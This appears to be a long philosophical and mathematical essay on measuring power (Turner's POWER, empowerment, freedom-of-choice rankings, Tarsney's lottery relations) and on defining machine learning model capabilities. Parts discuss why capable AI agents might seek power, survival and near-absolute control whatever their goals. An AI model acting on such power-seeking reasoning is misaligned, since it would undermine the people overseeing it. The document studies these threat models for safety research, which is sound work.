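Empowerment depends on how many futures an agent can produce, even if no one could care about the differences between them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from goals instead. They wanted to know whether highly capable artificial agents would tend to gain power whatever their goals, so they needed a definition of power that didn't depend on any particular goal.

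Let V(s, R) be the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can obtain from state s when the reward function is R. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, and let E stand for the average over reward functions drawn from D. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R) − R(s)].

Each part of the formula has a job:

- V(s, R) is how well an ideal agent could do if its goal were R.
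- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer do anything about.
- E averages over possible goals, so the agent's actual goal gets no special treatment.
- The discount weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns a total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

We find the agent's best policy for each goal separately, then average the results. If we averaged the goals first, every state might have the same average reward, in which case a prisoner and a king would get the same score.

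A common choice for D gives each state an independent reward, equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A castaway who can never leave his island then has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. If he can choose between two islands and stay on either, his POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. If instead he can stay in a cove or cross to an islet, but the tide always brings him back the next day, his POWER in the cove is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). For a patient castaway, with γ close to 1, this is about 0.58, which is less than 2/3 because he can spend only every other day on the islet even if he much prefers it.

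Turner and his colleagues also prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. A patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, therefore loses almost no POWER by making a move it can undo in one step, but may lose a lot by making one it can't.

The score depends on D. Even a dead end has the highest possible POWER if the only goal in D is to be there. This raises the question of whether any score could avoid assumptions about goals.

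### Two positions that the scores rank differently

In an invented example, position A lets an agent choose either of two outcomes with certainty. Position B has three possible outcomes and one action aimed at each. Each action reaches its intended outcome with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. In both positions, the agent keeps whatever outcome it gets.

Position A has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. In B, the maximum comes from using the three actions equally often. An observer then starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty about which action the agent took. Seeing the outcome still leaves

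−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.922 bits

of uncertainty, so the empowerment of B is 1.585 − 0.922, or about 0.66 bits.

Because the agent keeps its outcome, POWER is just the expected worth of that outcome, whatever the discount rate. If outcomes are worth independent uniform amounts between 0 and 1, the better of two is worth 2/3 on average. The best, middle and worst of three are worth 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on average, so an agent in B that aims for the best one can expect

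0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.675.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.66 |
| POWER (average optimal value) | 0.667 | 0.675 |

The scores disagree because unreliable actions lower empowerment much more than POWER. An observer inferring the agent's action from the outcome must allow for a miss every time, so even hits become less informative. But an agent that misses its favourite outcome still gets one of the others, which are worth half as much on average. The third option raises the expected worth of the best outcome from 0.667 to 0.75, and misses lower the agent's expected result by only 0.075.

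As the actions in B become more reliable, B's POWER overtakes A's once each action succeeds with probability 7/9, or about 0.78, but its empowerment overtakes A's only at about 0.90. Between these probabilities, the two measures rank A and B differently. Both rankings are reasonable, because someone sending signals would rather be in A, while someone who expects to be fairly content with second best would rather be in B.

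### The options in a position and the skill to use them

Some sequence of numbers will win next week's lottery, and one possible policy is to buy the ticket with that sequence. An ideal agent would follow that policy, so anyone in a ticket shop has high POWER. Turner admits that it seems wrong to say the customers have the power to win. The act-based analysis of ability faced the same difficulty with Louise's thousand tickets.

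Empowerment and POWER both rate the options a position offers to an ideal chooser, not how well a particular agent can use them. A novice and a grandmaster in the same chess position get the same score, because the same moves are open to both.

Turner's repair replaces the best possible policy with the one that this agent would actually follow. Let pol be a function that takes a goal R and gives the policy the agent would follow if R were its goal, and let Vₚₒₗ(s, R) be the expected discounted total that this policy obtains from s. For γ between 0 and 1, the revised score is

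POWERₚₒₗ(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[Vₚₒₗ(s, R) − R(s)].

He illustrates it with an agent that has an astronomically large number of actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and the rest lead to outcome 5. An agent that explores by trial and error will almost certainly never find outcomes 3 and 4.

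With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the right-hand side has a POWER of 3/4 and the left-hand side 2/3. But the explorer knows how to reach one outcome on the right and two on the left, so its revised scores are 1/2 and 2/3. At the starting point, its score is 1/2 while it acts at random and 3/4 once it knows how to reach three outcomes. If it learned to reach all five, its score would rise to 5/6, even though neither its position nor the world around it had changed.

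Skill can also reverse the ranking of positions A and B. Suppose an agent in B has never found out what the third action does, so it always aims for the better of the other two outcomes. It can expect 0.8 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.617, which is less than it would get in A.

The revised score still doesn't depend on what the agent wants, because it averages over the same range of goals as before. This makes it close to a numerical version of the two-part definition. But, as with the violin sonata, the score depends on when we suppose each wish began, so whoever measures it has to decide whether pol includes time to practise.

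The data are also much harder to get. The ordinary score needs only a model of the environment, but the revised one needs evidence of how this agent would do with goals it may never have had. The direct method is to draw a goal from D, give it to the agent, start the agent in state s and record the rewards it collects, then repeat this with many goals because results vary from goal to goal and by chance. Even with perfectly skilled agents, the gap between A and B would reach twice its standard error only after about 7,000 trials in each position, with a new goal each time. If the experimenter can't give the agent a new goal, as is usual with people, she has to rely on a model of what it would do.

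### Watching what the agent does

One way to avoid this work is to measure the influence of an agent's ordinary behaviour. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) does this for language models that browse websites or use other software. It defines effective empowerment as the average information that an agent's action carries about later states when the agent follows its own policy, so the formula doesn't require finding a maximum. The paper estimates this quantity by training neural networks on records of what the agents saw and did.

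The score reflects differences in skill. In a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the score fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits when the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting. The rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was 0.39 in a set of web-browsing tests and 0.71 in a set of customer-service tests.

However, an agent can score highly without achieving much. In tests on a copy of Reddit, one model went to external sites in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its score although it often failed its tasks. In the retail customer-service test, where every model did very badly, the smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.

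For measuring power, the opposite error is more serious. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, the action carries no information, so the agent's effective empowerment there is zero. The captain who always sails east by choice would score the same as one whose rudder is stuck. Song and his colleagues largely avoided this by giving their agents many different tasks, which in effect varied the agents' goals. Without that variation, anyone using the score to measure power would commit Morriss's exercise fallacy.

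### Counting the goals an agent could attain

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stay closer to Turner's repair. They use a score that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed in 2026. For each goal g on a list, the capability C(g) is the probability that the agent would attain g if it pursued g in its own way, with an optional discount for delay. The agent's individual power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers the goals on the list and a larger ζ gives more weight to reliability.

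Suppose the list contains the three outcomes available in position B, two of which are also available in position A. A skilled agent's capabilities for these outcomes are 1, 1 and 0 in A, and 0.8 each in B. With ζ = 1, A scores 1 and B scores log₂ 2.4, or about 1.26. With ζ = 2, A still scores 1 and B scores about 0.94. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1 because they hold that reliable attainment should count for more than uncertain attainment, but which position scores higher still depends on how far above 1 ζ is.

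The paper proves that an agent who can attain many distinct goals must also have a good deal of empowerment, but an agent with a good deal of empowerment may be unable to attain many goals. (Claude, a language model, derived the proofs, so they should be checked independently, but the examples are easy to verify by hand.) In one example, a user has four possible goals and an assistant controls which parts of a machine respond to her. Suppose the assistant lets her flip seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, at most one at each of three steps. She can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, which is 9 bits of empowerment, but she can't attain any of her goals. If the assistant instead freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she likes, her empowerment is only 3.7 bits.

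POWER avoids this result only if D leaves out goals about the switches. If every state has an independent random reward, all 128 settings of the switches count as things she might want, and a patient user could have more POWER with the switches than with access to her goals.

Another example resembles the lift with crossed wires. A machine at first gives its user whichever of two outcomes she asks for 90 per cent of the time, and neither otherwise. Someone then swaps the outcomes, so that she always gets the wrong one or neither. The result still gives an observer 0.9 bits of information about what she wanted, but both of her capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0. Her empowerment stays the same, because her choices still affect the outcome just as much. Her POWER also stays the same, because an ideal user would ask for the opposite of what she wanted. The swap lowers only a score based on what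 this user would do, and that score would recover once she noticed the swap.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the scores in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and a measure that rises with individual power ranked a pair of states in the same order about four times in five. This figure probably overstates how well they agree, because every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any of them.

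Records of ordinary use can't supply the capabilities, because they don't show how well users would have done at goals they weren't pursuing. They can show how often users attained the goals they pursued, and how many goals on the list a typical session satisfied, intentionally or not. From these two numbers the paper derives a minimum for how much outcomes reveal about users' goals. But this minimum can be above zero even if the system always frustrates its users, because outcomes can depend on goals without satisfying them. A father whose son always does the opposite of what he asks can still predict what the son will do. Anyone using the minimum to monitor users' power therefore also has to check the success rate.

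All these scores treat everyone except one agent as part of the environment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the usual formula for empowerment doesn't extend directly to several agents who affect one another, and proposes an extension. In a 2026 preprint cited by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the environments tested.

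## Can any two positions be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants?

Empowerment and POWER each give every position a number, so each can compare any two positions. But they rank positions A and B differently, and POWER's ranking depends on which goals we treat as likely. Ideally, a ranking would be complete, meaning that it compares every pair of positions, and would require no assumptions about what the agent wants. Economists looked for such a ranking by asking how much freedom a menu gives the person choosing from it.

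### Counting the options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms:

- No choice: any two menus with one option each give equal freedom.
- Some choice: a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom, or whether they tie.

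None of these axioms depends on how good the options are, and each sounds mild. But if the ranking is also transitive, together they require ranking menus by the number of options on them.

A restaurant's menus can illustrate why. By the first axiom, {soup} ties with {pie}. Adding fish to both keeps the tie, so {soup, fish} ties with {pie, fish}. {fish} also ties with {curry}, so adding pie to both shows that {pie, fish} ties with {pie, curry}. Therefore {soup, fish} ties with {pie, curry}, although they have no dish in common. The same steps show that all menus of the same size tie. By the second axiom, {soup, pie} ranks above {soup}. Adding fish to both keeps that order, so a menu of three dishes ranks above a menu of two, and the argument extends to larger menus.

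Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the first axiom. If we weaken the second axiom to say only that a second option doesn't reduce freedom, the only new possibility is that all menus tie. If we also let an added option turn a strict ranking into a tie, we can count options up to some maximum and ignore any beyond it, but the quality of the options still makes no difference.

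The economist Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, quote his example of two ways of getting home. In one case he can only hop on one leg, and in the other he can only walk normally. The axiom implies he is equally free in both cases. Sen thought this absurd, because he would much rather walk, and concluded that we can't judge effective freedom without considering preferences.

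This is a reasonable objection to a measure of how much someone's freedom is worth to him, but not to a measure of power. Sen has no power over how he gets home in either case. In the second case, he would have had to walk even if he had wanted to hop, so he is merely lucky that he likes walking.

Near-identical options, like the blue and red cars, are a more serious problem. Suppose one traveller can only take the blue car and another can only take a train, so their menus tie. If the red car becomes available to both, independence implies that their menus still tie, even though the first traveller has gained only a choice of colour while the second can now choose between road and rail.

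Basteck and Lojkine count two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference she could have, so the count depends on her possible preferences but not on her actual ones. For example, two cars that differ only in colour count as one option for someone who could never care about their colour, and as two for someone who might care slightly.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had tried a similar approach, based on what reasonable people might want in the agent's place. They considered the principle that a new option increases freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already on the menu, and otherwise makes no difference. They proved that the principle conflicts with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, but adding hopping to {walk} changes nothing.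 Since {walk, hop} beats {hop} but ties with {walk}, {walk} must beat {hop}, but the first axiom requires them to tie.

A measure of power should count an extra option as added power, even if no sensible person would use it. A man who could only walk and can now also hop has gained power over whether he hops.

### What different preferences agree on

Foster starts from a list of the preferences an agent might have. One menu gives at least as much effective freedom as another if, by every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other's.

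If the list contains only one preference, this ranking is complete, but it measures only how well the agent could satisfy that preference. If the list contains every possible preference, the ranking can compare two menus only when one contains the other. A list between these extremes can allow more comparisons than the full list. In Foster's example, Kamala wants dance scenes and no fights on some nights, and the reverse on others. Of four films, one is best for dancing, one is best for fighting, and the other two fall in between. Her two rankings of the films are exact opposites, but she would always rather choose between the first two films than between the other two, because one of the first two is her favourite on any night.

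The economist Kenneth Arrow thought a useful concept of freedom had to rank every pair of menus. He gave each possible preference a probability and a utility function, and ranked menus by the expected utility of the best option. Foster points out that counting options is a special case of this, in which every preference ordering is equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties with. Basteck and Lojkine prove that if a person is equally likely to rank the outcomes in any order, a longer menu improves her chance of getting her favourite, as in Clara's case, and also her chance of getting one of her top two, one of her top three, and so on.

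So although counting seems to assume nothing about preferences, it gives the same ranking as a particular assumption about how likely they are.

### Menus of lotteries

Tarsney asks the same question about agents whose choices have outcomes that unfold over time and depend on chance. He wants to know whether we can predict that artificial agents will seek power when we don't know their goals, so he needs a ranking we can use to predict which positions they would choose.

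He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice, and may include tossing a coin to decide. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every final outcome. An agent's position is a menu of lotteries, one for each strategy it could follow.

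With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents getting one outcome for certain. Position A lets the agent choose either of two outcomes or randomise between them, so the lotteries available there form one whole side of the triangle. In position B, each of three actions reaches its target outcome with probability 0.8, and the available lotteries form a smaller triangle in the middle.

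Both positions contain infinitely many lotteries, so we can't rank them by counting. Barberà and colleagues describe later work in which Pattanaik and Xu give axioms for infinite menus that allow a ranking by volume. For lotteries over three outcomes, the volume is an area. B fills 49 per cent of the large triangle, but A is a line, so its area is zero. An agent that can guarantee either of two outcomes would therefore score the same as an agent with no choice.

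Tarsney instead compares the sets of lotteries directly. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility for each outcome lies between 0 and 1. He treats its goals as random, subject to three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- Every range of utility functions has some probability, however small.
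- There is no chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

A power relation has predictive value in his sense only if we can infer something from it about the agent's choices under every distribution that meets these conditions. He defines four relations.

| Relation | When one position gives more power than another | Tarsney's result for an agent with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | More likely to choose it, but not certain to |
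| Interiority | All the other's lotteries lie strictly inside its own set | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose it, but not certain to |

The simplest case is inclusion, where one position offers every option another does and at least one more. If a captain who could sail east or west finds that she can also sail north, she can still do everything she could before. The extra option never makes her worse off, and for some goals it makes her better off.

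Interiority requires an improvement in every direction. If the actions in B became 90 per cent reliable, with a 5 per cent chance of each other outcome, the old triangle of lotteries would lie strictly inside the new one. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes would do better, because from any old lottery it could move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and other all-purpose resources have roughly this effect.

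The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that we can define power so that it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they have consequences. For example, an agent will accept a small enough risk of an outcome it dislikes in exchange for a position that is better by interiority.

The results also cover two familiar aims, survival and gaining information. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, and if it survived, it could usually produce the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

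### Does it matter which outcomes an agent controls?

We can't use inclusion to compare a choice between x and y with a choice between y and z, because neither set of options contains the other. Yet the two choices seem to give equal power. With Tarsney's permuted relations, we can relabel the outcomes before comparing the positions, so only the range of lotteries matters.

Even then, more power may not make a position more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's example, one position gives a fixed lottery with probabilities of 1/2 for x, 1/3 for y and 1/6 for z. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping x and y turns the first position's lottery into one of the second's, so the second position gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent prefers the second position exactly when it prefers y to x, which is as likely as not. The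 extra lottery, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), doesn't change this, because the only agents that would choose it would have chosen the second position without it.

Tarsney's results for the permuted relations also need a restriction that he doesn't state. His proof assumes that if relabelling turns one set of lotteries into another, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either set. That is true when the relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs, but it can be false when the relabelling rotates three outcomes. Consider three positions that each give a single fixed lottery:

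| | Chance of x | Chance of y | Chance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Position Q | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Position R | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Rotating the outcome labels turns any of P, Q and R into any other, so they tie under permuted inclusion. Suppose the agent likes exactly one outcome, which is equally likely to be x, y or z. It prefers Q to P if it likes y or z, so it chooses Q with probability 2/3. Similarly, it chooses R over Q and P over R, each with probability 2/3. Each position is therefore likely to be chosen over one of the others but not over the other, as in rock, paper, scissors. Adding a small chance of every other kind of goal, as Tarsney's conditions require, would barely change these probabilities.

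The same thing can happen with permuted interiority. Suppose an agent in P could also shift up to 0.05 of the probability between outcomes in any way it liked. P would then give strictly more power than Q, but this agent would still choose Q about two times in three. Both of Tarsney's positive results still hold if we allow only relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs.

None of the four relations ranks A and B. An agent in A can make an outcome certain, which an agent in B can't do under any relabelling. But every lottery in B gives all three outcomes positive probability, and no lottery in A does.

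### Striking out a slip or adding two

Tarsney proves that such gaps are unavoidable when there are three or more outcomes. We can follow the proof using just three.

Suppose a family chooses a holiday destination by drawing from a hat that holds one slip each for the sea, the mountains and the city. An agent in one position can remove a slip, which leaves even odds on the other two destinations. An agent in the other position can add two slips for one destination, which raises its chance to 3/5 and lowers the others to 1/5 each.

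An agent that dislikes only one destination, and is equally happy with the other two, would rather remove a slip, since it can then be sure of a good holiday. An agent that likes only one destination would rather add slips. If a destination the agent likes is worth 1 and one it dislikes is worth 0, the expected utilities are:

| | Removing a slip | Adding two slips |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one destination | 1 | 4/5 |
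| Likes only one destination | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A random agent will almost certainly choose to remove a slip if nearly all agents are of the first kind, and to add two if nearly all are of the second. Tarsney's conditions allow both distributions, because neither favours any particular destination. So a ranking that puts either position first will give the wrong prediction for one of the distributions. Ranking the positions as equal doesn't help, because under each distribution a random agent is much more likely to choose one than the other.

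In general, an agent prefers to remove a slip if it values its second choice at more than a third of the way from its worst destination to its best, and to add slips if less. So to predict which it prefers, we need to know something about how much agents typically value their second choice, but not which destination it is.

This doesn't rule out a numerical score for every position. Tarsney mentions one that takes the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all the sets. For the set {sea, city}, this probability is 1 for an agent that can remove the mountains slip and 4/5 for one that can add two slips for the sea or the city. Over all eight sets, including the empty set and the set of all three destinations, the average is about 0.69 for removing a slip and 0.65 for adding two. Empowerment gives 0.58 and 0.21 bits, and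 POWER with independent uniform rewards gives 0.625 and 0.6. All three scores rank removing a slip higher, but none of them reflects the fact that someone who likes only one destination would rather add slips.

Tarsney rules out a complete ranking that also predicts which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. A score can still be useful for other purposes, but whoever proposes it has to explain what a higher score means, since an agent would not always prefer the higher-scoring position.

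### Near-absolute power

An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty and, by randomising, any lottery over outcomes. Its position includes every option that any other position could offer, so it ranks above every position that lacks some of them, whatever the agent wants.

Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney points out that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Suppose an agent could add enough slips that its chosen destination came up 98 times in 100 and each of the other two came up once. If it liked only one destination, its expected utility would be 0.98, compared with 0.5 if it could remove a slip instead. If it disliked only one, its expected utility would be 0.99, compared with 1. In general, an agent that chooses a position where it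 can give any outcome a probability of at least 0.98 never loses more than 0.02 in expected utility compared with choosing another position.

Such power would therefore tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice or risk a great deal to get it. In a world with many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power, an agent usually has to give up some options to gain others. Tarsney concedes that his results may be of little use for predicting what agents would do in such a world.

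### Living without a complete ranking

The most cautious approach is to compare only positions that can be ranked without assumptions about goals. This avoids false precision, and it is enough to show that a prisoner would gain power if someone unlocked his cell and changed nothing else. But most real choices involve trade-offs, as Tarsney admits, so this approach often doesn't provide the comparisons people need. Even limited knowledge of what agents might want can help, as it did with Kamala's films.

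Someone who needs a complete ranking can instead choose a distribution of goals, as Arrow did and as POWER requires, and defend it. For the holiday draw, if the value of each destination is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, there is a two-thirds chance that an agent will prefer to remove a slip. If families usually have one destination in mind and care little about the others, that assumption is wrong and the ranking may be too. Foster suggests testing whether a comparison still holds when the probabilities change. A comparison holds under every change only if it is the same for every possible preference, so this test also shows how much of a ranking depends on the chosen distribution.

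Even the right distribution over goals may not give a score that predicts every choice. Positions P, Q and R have the same POWER, because an agent with random goals would do equally well in each on average. Yet if each agent likes only one outcome, agents are twice as likely to choose Q over P as the reverse, and they also tend to choose R over Q and P over R. No score could predict all three choices, because they form a cycle.

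If the question is about a particular outcome, we can compare the highest and lowest probability that each agent could give it, without combining different goals. An agent that can remove a slip can give the sea any chance from 0 to 1/2, while one that can add two slips can give it any chance from 1/5 to 3/5. A parent who fears that the agent might send the family to the sea should therefore worry more about the second agent, while one who wants the agent to keep them away from the sea should prefer the first.

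Any two positions can be ranked by the highest probability they allow for the outcome, or by the lowest. Neither ranking depends on what the agent wants or is likely to want. Together, the two probabilities extend the two-part definition to cases that involve chance. The highest is the outcome's probability if a skilled agent wanted to bring it about, and the lowest is its probability if that agent wanted to prevent it. Both are 1 for an inevitable outcome and 0 for an impossible one.

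This seems the best approach when people can name the outcomes they care about. They can define those outcomes as broadly as they like, so someone who cares only about getting to work by road can treat the red and blue cars as one outcome. But this approach doesn't show which agent has more power overall. To decide that from the ranges for the sea, the mountains and the city, we would have to decide how much each destination matters, and whether it matters more to be able to bring an outcome about or to prevent it.

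## What does it mean to say that an AI model can do something it does not do?

Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse requests for computer viruses, and the model has never written one. Someone may still claim that it can write viruses, just as they may claim that Robinson Crusoe can watch an opera he dislikes. The claim about Crusoe means that he would watch the opera if he wanted to. The claim about the model may not have the same kind of meaning, because it isn't clear that a language model wants anything.

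In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis of ability to machine learning models. They don't assume that models are agents, and they point out that we already say that things other than agents have abilities, as when we say that warm air can hold more moisture. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites their account as the philosophical definition of a capability.

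### Where does the model end?

The core of a language model is a mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score that reflects how likely that token is to come next. The function can't answer a question without other software, which divides the question into tokens, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, and runs the function again until the answer is complete. A company that sells access to a model often adds hidden instructions before the user's first message, filters that block some requests and answers, and tools such as a search engine.

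Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model. They treat everything else, including the wording of the prompt, as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase. They draw the line there because evaluators hold the core function fixed in every test and vary the rest. They accept that this division is largely a convention. Harding and Sharadin would treat a complicated program that links many calls to a model as a new model.

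Whether an AI system can do something depends on what we count as part of the system. For example, a language model that often gets long multiplications wrong may do them perfectly with a calculator. The model and calculator together can multiply long numbers, but this doesn't show that the model can do so alone.

A filter has the opposite effect. If a filter blocks every virus before it reaches the user, the model and filter together can't supply one, but Harding and Sharadin hold that the model keeps its general ability to write one. The filter masks this ability, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. The model lacks the ability to supply a virus in that deployment, and this ability corresponds to Morriss's ableness.

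Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, use the same comparison to warn against measuring the glass and its box together when we mean to measure the glass. They think no boundary around what is measured is right for every purpose, but that evaluators must state which one they chose. The boundary is especially unclear in studies of whether an AI system helps a group of people do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer. The result may depend more on the group's skills and motivation than on the system.

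### Luck, bad conditions and coincidence

The simplest test of whether a model can add is to give it one sum and check its answer. Harding and Sharadin use this test's failings to work out what an account of capabilities has to explain.

A single right answer doesn't show that a model can do a task, because it may be luck. An imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random, could give any answer that a good model could. If its vocabulary had 50,000 tokens and "57" was one of them, its first token in reply to "What is 23 + 34?" would be correct once in 50,000 tries on average. To rule out luck, we need to see reliable success across a range of sums.

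How reliably a model must do something to count as able to do it depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for something like hate speech, we may be concerned if the model produces it in any situation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for a model's probability of success. A task below the lower threshold, which is tiny, counts as effectively impossible for the model, and a task above the higher one counts as reliably solvable. Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning.

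A single wrong answer can mislead us about what a model can do, too. An expert who can recognise forged vases may fail to do so in a dark room, so people can perform worse than their competence allows. Language models often do better on the same questions if the prompt includes solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. On one set of puzzles, they improved when researchers changed how the software divided the text into tokens. In Harding and Sharadin's view, such changes make a capability easier to elicit but don't create it.

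Even reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but this is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin also cite real cases. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. GPT-4 did well on a set of questions about cause and effect, but it had largely memorised the set.

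According to Harding and Sharadin, most people in machine learning assume that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some background conditions. This is a version of the existential analysis of ability. It rules out lucky answers and allows for failures under bad conditions, but it doesn't rule out coincidence, because a shortcut or a memorised answer can reliably produce the right output.

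### Success when the output is directed at the task

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional. On their definition, a model M is able to do a task if and only if, in some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries for that task:

if M's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, then M succeeds at the task.

A query is one instance of the task, such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34. The evaluator has to decide in advance which queries to use and what counts as success.

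"Directed at" replaces "tries" from the older analysis. Explaining something as directed at an end means explaining it by what it is for, and we can judge such an explanation by its predictions. For example, we can explain the bend in a plant's stem as directed at reaching the light, and test this by moving the lamp, without supposing that the plant wants anything. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for this condition, but say that their analysis doesn't depend on whether it really is trying.

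A model's output can be an attempt at a task even when it is wrong. If a model gives 23 + 34 as 56, 24 + 34 as 57, and so on, always one too low, the best explanation is that it is adding badly.

This definition covers only half of what power requires. A model satisfies it by succeeding when its output is directed at the task, even if the model could not avoid doing the task. Suppose a model completed a famous quotation whenever the opening words appeared in its input, whatever its instructions. The model would be able to recite the quotation but would have no power over whether it did.

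### Changing the sum and changing the wording

To find out whether an output is directed at a task, Harding and Sharadin propose a test with two conditions:

- the output changes when the evaluator makes a relevant change to the input;
- the output stays the same when the evaluator makes an irrelevant change.

Suppose a model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change for addition, so a model that is adding should change its answer from 57 to 58. Rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is an irrelevant change, so the model should still answer 57.

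The model told to output 57 fails the first condition because it would still answer 57 if the sum were 24 + 34. If the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen to answer 57, but it fails the second condition because its answer would probably change if the user wrote "plus" instead of "+".

The evaluator has to choose relevant changes that alter the right answer. Replacing 23 + 34 with 22 + 35 changes both numbers, but a model that adds should still answer 57.

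Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant. It is also hard to know how much rewording rules out a memorised answer. And no test of behaviour can separate two capabilities that would always produce the same outputs. Understanding a language and tracking which words tend to occur together could be an example, if those are different capabilities. Harding and Sharadin therefore allow other tests, including ones that examine the computation inside the model.

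### Throwing away the outputs that were not attempts

The definition leads to a procedure with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every query through the model.
4. Test whether each output was directed at the task, using a test fixed in advance, and discard those that were not.
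5. Conclude that the model has the capability if, in at least one set of conditions, it succeeds reliably on the queries that remain. Otherwise, conclude that it lacks the capability.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 sums and replies to 300 of them with a joke. Of the other 700 answers, 665 are correct. An ordinary benchmark would score the model at 66.5 per cent, but this procedure scores it at 95 per cent because it excludes the jokes, which aren't attempts at addition.

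Unless the test is fixed in advance, an evaluator who wants a high score could label every wrong answer as something other than an attempt. But even an honest evaluator can discard too many answers. Suppose a model gets 23 + 34 right when the question uses "+" and wrong when it uses "plus". The difference in wording is irrelevant to the sum, so the test implies that the model wasn't adding. The procedure then discards the wrong answer, although it seems more natural to say that the model adds unreliably.

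This problem is likely to be common. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that theories of human testing treat most errors as random, whereas wording, settings and context shift the results of AI models systematically. In the simplest of the theories they consider, the score on question i is

score = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + random error,

where θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on the question, and the next three terms are the effects of the wording x, of settings such as the randomness of sampling h, and of the context c. A benchmark usually includes only one wording of each question, so its scores mix θᵢ with s(xᵢ).

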